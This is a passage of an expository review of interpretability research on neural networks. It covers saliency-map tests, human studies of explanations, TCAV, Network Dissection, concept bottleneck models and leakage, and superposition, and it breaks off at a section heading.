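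Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by occlusion. They blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's score fell, averaging over 1,000 images. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient on this measure, the reverse of their order in the weight-randomisation test. The researchers acknowledge that blurring produces unnatural images and is also an imperfect criterion. They advise using randomisation as a yes-or-no check on whether a map responds to the weights at all.

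This seems right, but guided backpropagation did badly even as a yes-or-no check. Its maps of Inception v3 hardly changed when every layer was random, so intact lower layers can't explain the similarity.

### What people can do with the maps

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering two kinds of heat map and two methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the names of the categories so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for GradCAM, which had passed both of Adebayo and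 colleagues' tests:

| | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: people believed the prediction | 72% | 67% |
| ImageNet: people believed the prediction | 71% | 55% |
| Birds: people found the correct answer among four | 71% | 26% |
| ImageNet: people found the correct answer among four | 51% | 30% |
| Birds: people found the network's answer among four | 69% | 54% |
| ImageNet: people found the network's answer among four | 48% | 36% |

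Guessing among four options gives 25%. People did little better than that when the network was wrong, which isn't surprising, since the maps came from the same mistaken network. The first two rows are more worrying, because people believed wrong predictions about birds almost as often as right ones. Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, and they asked for the largest margin when the stakes were high.

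A map might still teach people how a network behaves in general. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the network's output for seven new images, shown without maps so that a map could not leak the answer. One group saw maps unrelated to the network, in case any colourful overlay makes people pay more attention.

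In one of the three tasks, the network told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. In the last, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The scores below are people's accuracy divided by that of participants who saw no maps, averaged over the three rounds. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement.

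| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The maps were most useful when people only needed to know which part of the image the network relied on. Once people saw the snow light up instead of the animal, they could predict the network's mistakes. No map helped with the foxes. Colin, Fel and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the important features are but not what they are. When an ear is highlighted, the viewer can't tell whether the network is using its length, colour or pointed tip, and this matters most when both categories have similar-looking ears. In support of this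 explanation, the study found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike.

They also measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-rated pixels and recording how far the network's score dropped. Methods that did well on this measure were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Improving a method's deletion score may therefore not make the method any easier to learn from.

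### A theorem about maps that add up

Some methods have mathematical guarantees that make them look safer than a plain gradient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine two such guarantees, which hold for Integrated Gradients and for SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. Write φ*ⱼ* for the importance that a method assigns to input *j*. A method is complete if the importances add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

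Σ*ⱼ* φ*ⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from the baseline

A heat map method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the method gives each input the same importance it would give that input if the model were that input's function alone.

According to the theorem, no rule for reading these importances alone can guarantee better than random guessing when the question is how the model behaves near *x*, for instance whether raising an input would raise the output. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible models contains many functions made of straight pieces, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

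An example with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is *x* = 1. Model A is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at *x* = 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example, so completeness requires an importance of 1 in both cases. But raising the input slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient, to which the theorem doesn't apply, captures this difference, with +1 for A and −2 for B. However, the gradient is only reliable for very small changes.

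Like the theorem about feature visualization, this one concerns the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on eight standard datasets and found that the methods could fail there too. They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it directly by running the model many times with the input changed accordingly.

Other results trace the problem to correlated inputs, and neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

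### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number that would seem to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that saliency maps of random networks are one example of a wider problem. Researchers have also obtained convincing results from untrained networks by using probes (small classifiers trained to detect a chosen property from activations), by searching for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, and by using sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers.

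The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view an explanation is a simplified model of the network, inferred from limited data, that answers certain questions with some error. Researchers should state which questions they mean (μ), what form the explanation may take, and how they measure error (*D*). The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions *q*:

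*L*(*e*) = E over *q* from μ of [ *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*) ]

For a saliency map, the questions might be how far the score would move if each region changed.

Researchers should then test the result against alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. They apply the method to *B* randomised networks and count the number, *k*, whose explanations fit them at least as well as the original explanation fits the trained network. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), so 20 randomised networks are enough to get below 0.05 if *k* is 0. This avoids one of Binder and colleagues' objections to the weight test. A noisy map differs from every other map, but being noisy doesn't help it here because it doesn't fit any network well.

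The paper applies the test to probes. Probes at every layer of the language model BERT could classify film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model called Pythia. Much of this information was already present in the numbers the model starts from for each token, and remained after passing through random layers. The trained layers added a modest amount, which was clearly significant by the end of the network. Comparing a network with randomised copies therefore separates what it has computed from what was already in its input, which a comparison with guessing can't do.

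More than one explanation can pass the test. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" both predict every output correctly. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Ruling out the one that mentions only A takes a second experiment, which does the same to B. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until such experiments rule some out, but in a large network researchers often don't know which experiments to run.

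## Measuring a network against concepts people choose

Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, argues in the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* that people communicate in concepts. She points out that people describe a photograph by saying it shows a dog with "really puffy hair", not by listing the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. Heat maps work at the level of pixels, which may be why they didn't help people tell how the network sorted foxes. Kim prefers to let a person name a concept and then measure how much the network depends on it. A doctor could check whether a network that diagnoses cancer relies on fused glands, as doctors do, or on an irrelevant bluish tint in some of the images.

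Kim isn't seeking a complete account of the network. She compares the network to a chainsaw, which people can use safely without knowing how it works, as long as they know what to be careful of.

### Testing whether stripes matter to zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether "striped" matters to a trained network's category "zebra", a researcher would:

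1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For one category, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures of each concept, from an image search.
2. Feed both sets to the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It divides the space of activations with a flat boundary.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side (the boundary's normal vector). This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
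5. For each zebra photograph, work out whether a tiny step along *v* would raise the network's score for "zebra".
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which it would. This is the TCAV score.

In symbols, with *f*(*x*) for the layer's activation on photograph *x* and *h* for the zebra score as a function of that activation:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

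Suppose the layer has two neurons. Striped pictures have an average activation of (5, 4), random pictures average (2, 0), and both sets spread out equally in every direction. The boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the averages. From the random average to the striped one, activation rises by 3 on the first neuron and 4 on the second, so scaling this difference to length 1 gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

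| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | *S* for "striped", *v* = (0.6, 0.8) | *S* for a random concept, *v* = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | (−1, 2) | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| D | (3, −1) | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| E | (1, −2) | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.8** |

The "concept" in the last column is just a handful of random pictures, yet it scores as high as "striped", so a single high score is not evidence of anything. Kim and colleagues typically train the vector 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Five runs for "striped" might give 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.76 and *t* is 6.5, a value that would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. A random concept's vector is as likely to point one way as the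 opposite way, so five runs might give 0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, with an average of 0.48 and a *t* close to zero. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a high score for "dotted" in zebras failed this test.

The score counts only the sign of *S*, so it doesn't measure how much stripes contribute to the decision. A score of 0.8 means that a step towards "striped" would strengthen the "zebra" prediction, even if only slightly, for 80% of the zebra photographs.

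Some results were expected, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others exposed biases in the training photographs, such as the relevance of "female" to aprons. To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, since a network that relied on the captions would do badly. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched these results. Fifty people who used saliency maps to judge whether the image or the caption was more important were right only 52% of the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

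TCAV also helped explain the behavior of a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The network's grade for mild cases was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network often graded mild cases too high. The doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV only measures the model's sensitivity to concepts and cannot change it.

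### Matching neurons to labelled regions

TCAV starts from a concept and finds a direction for it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from single units and searched a long list of concepts for the one that best fits each unit. To build the list, they merged several collections of photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, often pixel by pixel. The merged dataset, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts.

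For each unit (here, a channel of a convolutional network), the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It marks the regions above that level and compares them with the regions that people labelled with a concept:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", where the intersection and union are both total areas over the whole dataset. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the "dog" regions cover 120 and they share 20, the IoU is 20/200, or 0.1. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share more than about 8% of their area. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

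Raters judged Network Dissection's labels to be reasonable but not as good as human ones. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some disagreements are hard to settle. For example, people said one unit detected windows, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered".

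The method also provided evidence on whether it makes sense to label single neurons. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them. A later layer could undo the mixing exactly, so no information needed for classification was lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This result counts against an earlier study's claim that random combinations of units are as interpretable as the units themselves.

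### Networks that name the concepts first

An ordinary network may not represent the concepts a person chooses. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) therefore built chosen concepts into the network. One stage, *g*, predicts the concepts from the image *x*, and another, *f*, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Their network for knee x-rays estimates ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Another network predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and uses them to identify which of 200 species it belongs to.

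In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts, while in sequential training it learns from the predictions of an already trained *g*. Joint training trains both stages at once to reduce the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, so a larger λ gives the concepts more weight.

| | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
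| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck increased error on birds but not on x-rays. It also lets a person correct the concepts the network predicts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that one value, and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With λ at 0.01, however, the joint x-ray model had learned concepts that matched the real ones poorly, and correcting them made its grades slightly worse.

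Koh and colleagues also used these models to criticise methods that look for concepts after training. Linear classifiers like those TCAV uses got 9% of the bird attributes wrong when applied to an ordinary network, whereas the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. Even with a good direction for "narrow joint space", it is unclear how to change only what a network computes about that concept. Kim, who worked on both methods, told Quanta Magazine that many important models are already in use and nobody is going to replace them, so researchers need methods that work on finished networks.

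The 3% figure makes the bottleneck look better than it is. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the attributes marked in most photographs of that species. A network that recognises a crow can then predict "black wings" without using the part of the image that shows the wings.

### What else a concept score contains

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept bottleneck model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

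This happened because a concept score is a probability that depends on what the digit looks like. A 9 might get 0.03 for "is a 4" and a 0 might get 0.001. A person reads both as "no", but the next stage can use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept stage without reference to odd and even numbers, so leakage doesn't require joint training. Even meaningless concepts, which they defined by cutting the space of images at random, leaked information about the digits.

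Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Someone who knew the true values of those two concepts could rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model reached 99.9%, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number. This makes the model's reasoning easy to misread. For example, a score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves don't, because the score may also carry other information.

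Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measure this leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains more information about the answer, or about the other concepts, than the concept's true value does. In the digits example, the true value contained no such information. They trace leakage to incomplete lists of concepts, too little weight on the concepts in training, concept scores that can hold too much information, and a final stage of the wrong form. In one of their examples, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model may learn to encode signs of this in its score for the tumour's appearance. A doctor who corrects that score would then change the recommendation for reasons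 unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

### Plugging the leak or allowing it

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the answer stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, a 2022 paper, reports that this brought accuracy back to near 50% on two made-up datasets whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage, though, as Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can also capture a good deal about the images.

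Other repairs keep the probabilities but penalise the extra information during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information about the answer, and leakage between concepts also fell. It also uses correction to test faithfulness. If replacing a model's predicted concept values with the true ones makes its answers worse, the model must have been using information that the correction removed. The models in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) did well on such a test, with accuracy rising steadily as a simulated user corrected more groups of concepts. Models with strict yes-or-no concepts started far less accurate and improved more slowly over the first few corrections.

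Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks it is a mistake to try to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. He proposes representing the missing information separately and training the model to answer correctly after someone has corrected every concept. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled neurons identified 73% of birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model with very little leakage. The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. Of the five inputs that mattered most to each species, they shared 4.3 on average, about the same number as were shared by two copies of the low-leakage model that differed only in their random starting points.

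Espinosa Zarlenga adds that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for a strict yes-or-no bottleneck. Such a model may miss things about birds, but its answer follows entirely from the listed concepts, so a reader can see how it went wrong. When a model has 500 unlabelled neurons, a reader can see only part of the reason for each answer.

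His training method also assumes that someone corrects every concept, but in practice people correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that correcting only some concepts can make a model's output worse. Suppose a model adds one to a patient's grade for bone spurs and one for a narrow joint. A patient has spurs and a normal joint, but the model predicts no spurs and a narrow joint. The two errors cancel, so the model gives the correct grade of 1. If a radiologist corrects only the spurs, the grade rises to 2.

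Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts *S* as the change in the model's average error:

η(*S*) = (average error after correcting *S*) − (average error with no corrections)

They prove that η can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. In their experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga's training method reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few. They add a penalty for each correction in a sequence that increases the error. Combining this penalty with Espinosa Zarlenga's method made such increases much rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them.

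### Whose examples, and how many concepts

All these methods depend on a collection of labelled examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when that collection changes. They explained the same scene classifier using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. A simple method that predicts the network's output from the concepts in an image explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

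TCAV had the same problem. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors from the two collections. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles, although each vector was good at recognising the concept within its own collection. Kim and colleagues' t-test can't detect this, because it varies the random pictures but keeps the concept's examples the same. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector also depends on which random pictures the researcher draws and on chance in training the classifier. Repeated runs can reveal both of these kinds of variation.

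Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. But few datasets have concept labels, so researchers often have to use whichever labeled ones are available.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a network could be using the concepts that appear in its explanations. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but each of these was harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a network recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first recognising toilets. Across the Broden dataset, the median concept scored 7.6% on a measure of learnability, compared with 37.5% for the median scene. This doesn't prove that the explanations are false, since the test used a different network's activations and rare objects offer few examples to learn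 from. Ramaswamy and colleagues ask only that explanations use concepts that are easier to learn than the category they explain.

A person reading an explanation may have to consider many concepts. Network Dissection draws on 1,197 and the bird model on 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to tick the concepts they could see in a photograph. The participants then had to guess which of four options was the network's answer, using scores calculated from their ticks.

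| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs, no concepts | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

When people chose among explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64, even though longer explanations matched the network more often. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. That limit reflects what people prefer as much as what they can use, because they predicted the network's answer about equally well with 8 concepts as with 32, and nobody tried the task with more than 32. Concept explanations also had only a small advantage over plain example photographs, and that result is harder to dismiss.

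Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used only six concepts to test whether a bottleneck model helps people make decisions. In two studies, 705 participants either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. With emails, people were right 76% of the time on their own, 81% when they saw the model's prediction, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. Overall, the three kinds of help did not differ significantly. But when the model was wrong, people who could see but not edit its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction. This is encouraging, because people given heat maps had been poor at noticing a network's mistakes. Across both studies, adding concepts to the prediction helped only when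 the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively changed them.

### What is missing from the list

A method that starts from a list of concepts can only show whether those concepts matter. If a network recognises zebras mainly by the dry grass around them, "striped" may still get a high TCAV score, and nobody will discover the grass's role unless they think to test for it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, a unit that matches an ordinary concept will score badly if the concept isn't in Broden. A low score can therefore mean that the unit is uninterpretable or that the list is too short.

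In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in images, trained networks to rely on them, and tested whether explanations would expose a signal to someone who didn't know what it was. Heat maps, TCAV-style concept methods and rankings of influential training examples were all ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to score explanations and concludes that some may reveal unknown signals.

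Kim answers that experts usually have concepts in mind already. The doctor who worked on retinopathy had many ideas about what the network might be doing and was excited that she could test them. This is a good defence of TCAV as a way to check suspicions, but the planted blur was a problem because nobody suspected it.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a bottleneck model's accuracy when its concepts are given as probabilities with its accuracy when they are strictly yes or no. A large gap may mean that the list of concepts is inadequate, but it doesn't show which concepts to add. Developers can also have a language model write a longer list, as in the "label-free" models that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. But Espinosa Zarlenga observes that these still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their lists must be missing something too, and they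 can include only what someone can put into words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that methods which need human labels mostly sample the overlap between a network's concepts and people's. They therefore give little idea of how much lies outside it, including any concepts for which people have no word.

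## What a single neuron stands for

Network Dissection labels each unit with the concept that fits it best, which makes sense only if the unit stands for one thing. The best-known counterexample is a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to both cats and cars. In 2020 a group of researchers took it as evidence that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated things, and much of the field stopped trying to interpret individual neurons directly. In 2026 one member of that group said that the neuron actually detects a single shape.

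### Cat faces and car fronts

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues urged researchers to study networks as natural scientists study organisms, starting with single neurons and the weights that connect them. Many of the neurons they described had an obvious subject, such as curves or dogs' heads, but neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Pictures generated to activate it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that it wasn't responding to some subtle property these things share. They called the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it appears to respond to several unrelated things.

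A polysemantic neuron makes a network harder to understand. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and cars, nobody can tell from its activation alone which of them a photograph shows. Its weights are also ambiguous. If it has a large weight towards the category "sports car", a cat's face should also push the network a little towards "sports car", unless another neuron cancels the effect.

*Zoom In* also described a group of neurons that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. One layer of GoogLeNet has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, it feeds into several neurons whose pictures mostly show dogs, rather than into another car detector. The researchers inferred that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which a later layer could recover it. Few photographs show both a dog and a car, so the two would rarely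 interfere, and the network would free a neuron for something else.

### Three features in two neurons

The name for this arrangement is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and the network has to keep track of cats, cars and boats. It could give cats and cars a neuron each, but then it would have no room for boats. Or it could use three directions 120° apart, like the arms of a three-pointed star:

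cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer measures how far the activation lies along that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| The photograph shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
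| a cat and a car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer recovers a single feature exactly, because each direction overlaps the other two by −0.5 and the layer discards negative numbers. When two features are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if cats, cars and boats seldom appear in the same photograph. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, since neuron 1 responds to all three and neuron 2 goes up for cars and down for boats.

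Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022, that training can produce such arrangements. Their smallest networks squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild it:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, *b* is a list of constants (all zero in the table above), and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In one experiment, the network had two numbers to store five features of differing importance. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

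Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they can represent far more features per neuron than a small layer can. In a space of *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

The toy networks showed that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two ideas as one. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for it. For example, two features could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons still respond to both features. Bau and colleagues'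 random mixtures of channels likewise made units harder to label without losing any information.

Superposition nevertheless became the leading explanation. If a network can pack its features in many almost equally good ways, the mixture in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers learn little from studying it. Many therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to recover the overlapping directions, and studied those directions instead of the neurons.

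### A different meaning on each dataset

The choice of examples can also hide a neuron's other meanings. Someone who looked up the cat-and-car neuron's strongest responses in a collection of pet photographs would call it a cat detector, because that label would fit every example they saw. With traffic photographs, they would call it a car detector for the same reason.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) lists the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT, using four collections of text: two sets of questions, Wikipedia and a set of novels. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often had a clear theme, but its top sentences in another collection often had a different theme or none.

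Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how much a sentence concerns the distant past and one for how much it concerns music. In a history textbook, almost nothing concerns music, so the sentences that activate the neuron most are all about the distant past. In a magazine of concert reviews, they are all about music. Someone who saw only one of these lists would miss that the neuron responds to both topics.

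Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion to two facts: any ordinary collection of text covers only a small part of the range of sentences English allows, and sentences from different collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. They found the same illusion in weighted combinations of neurons, so interpreting directions instead of single neurons doesn't avoid it. They advised testing any proposed meaning on several datasets. Network Dissection has much the same weakness, because its labels also change with the dataset.

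### Labels written by a language model

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and people can't study each of them on four datasets. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, handed the job to GPT-4. They used it to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation written beside each token, and writes a short label.
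2. GPT-4 receives the label and other passages without activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score.

Suppose a neuron has the real activations in the first row below, and GPT-4 has to make predictions from one of two labels.

| | The | old | car | stopped | there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
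| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "vehicles" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "movement" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

This turns a judgement about meaning into a number. It amounts to the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, with a language model in place of the person. The results were poor. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's labels captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

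A neuron may score low because it has no theme, because GPT-4 missed the theme, or because GPT-4 found the theme but predicted badly from it. Bills and colleagues' figure is therefore a better estimate of the share of neurons that this procedure could label in 2023 than of the share that have a meaning.

Labels with high scores can still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues (2023), put such labels through two tests. The first checked whether a neuron was active for the text its label describes and inactive for other text. For a label such as "years from 2000 to 2003", the researchers wrote text that mentioned those years and text that didn't, then counted the errors. The second checked whether the model used the neuron in the way the label suggests. The researchers copied the neuron's activation from a sentence about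 one year into a sentence about another and looked at whether the model's later predictions about the year changed accordingly. Even the labels that had scored best had high error rates on the first test, and copying their neurons' activations had little or no effect on the model's predictions.

The second test is a strict one for these labels, which described what activates a neuron, not its effects. If fifty neurons carry the same information, changing one of them may do very little. But the first test measures exactly what the labels described. Even with a high correlation on a handful of passages, a neuron could evidently ignore much that fits its label and respond to much that doesn't.

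### A shape that cats and cars share

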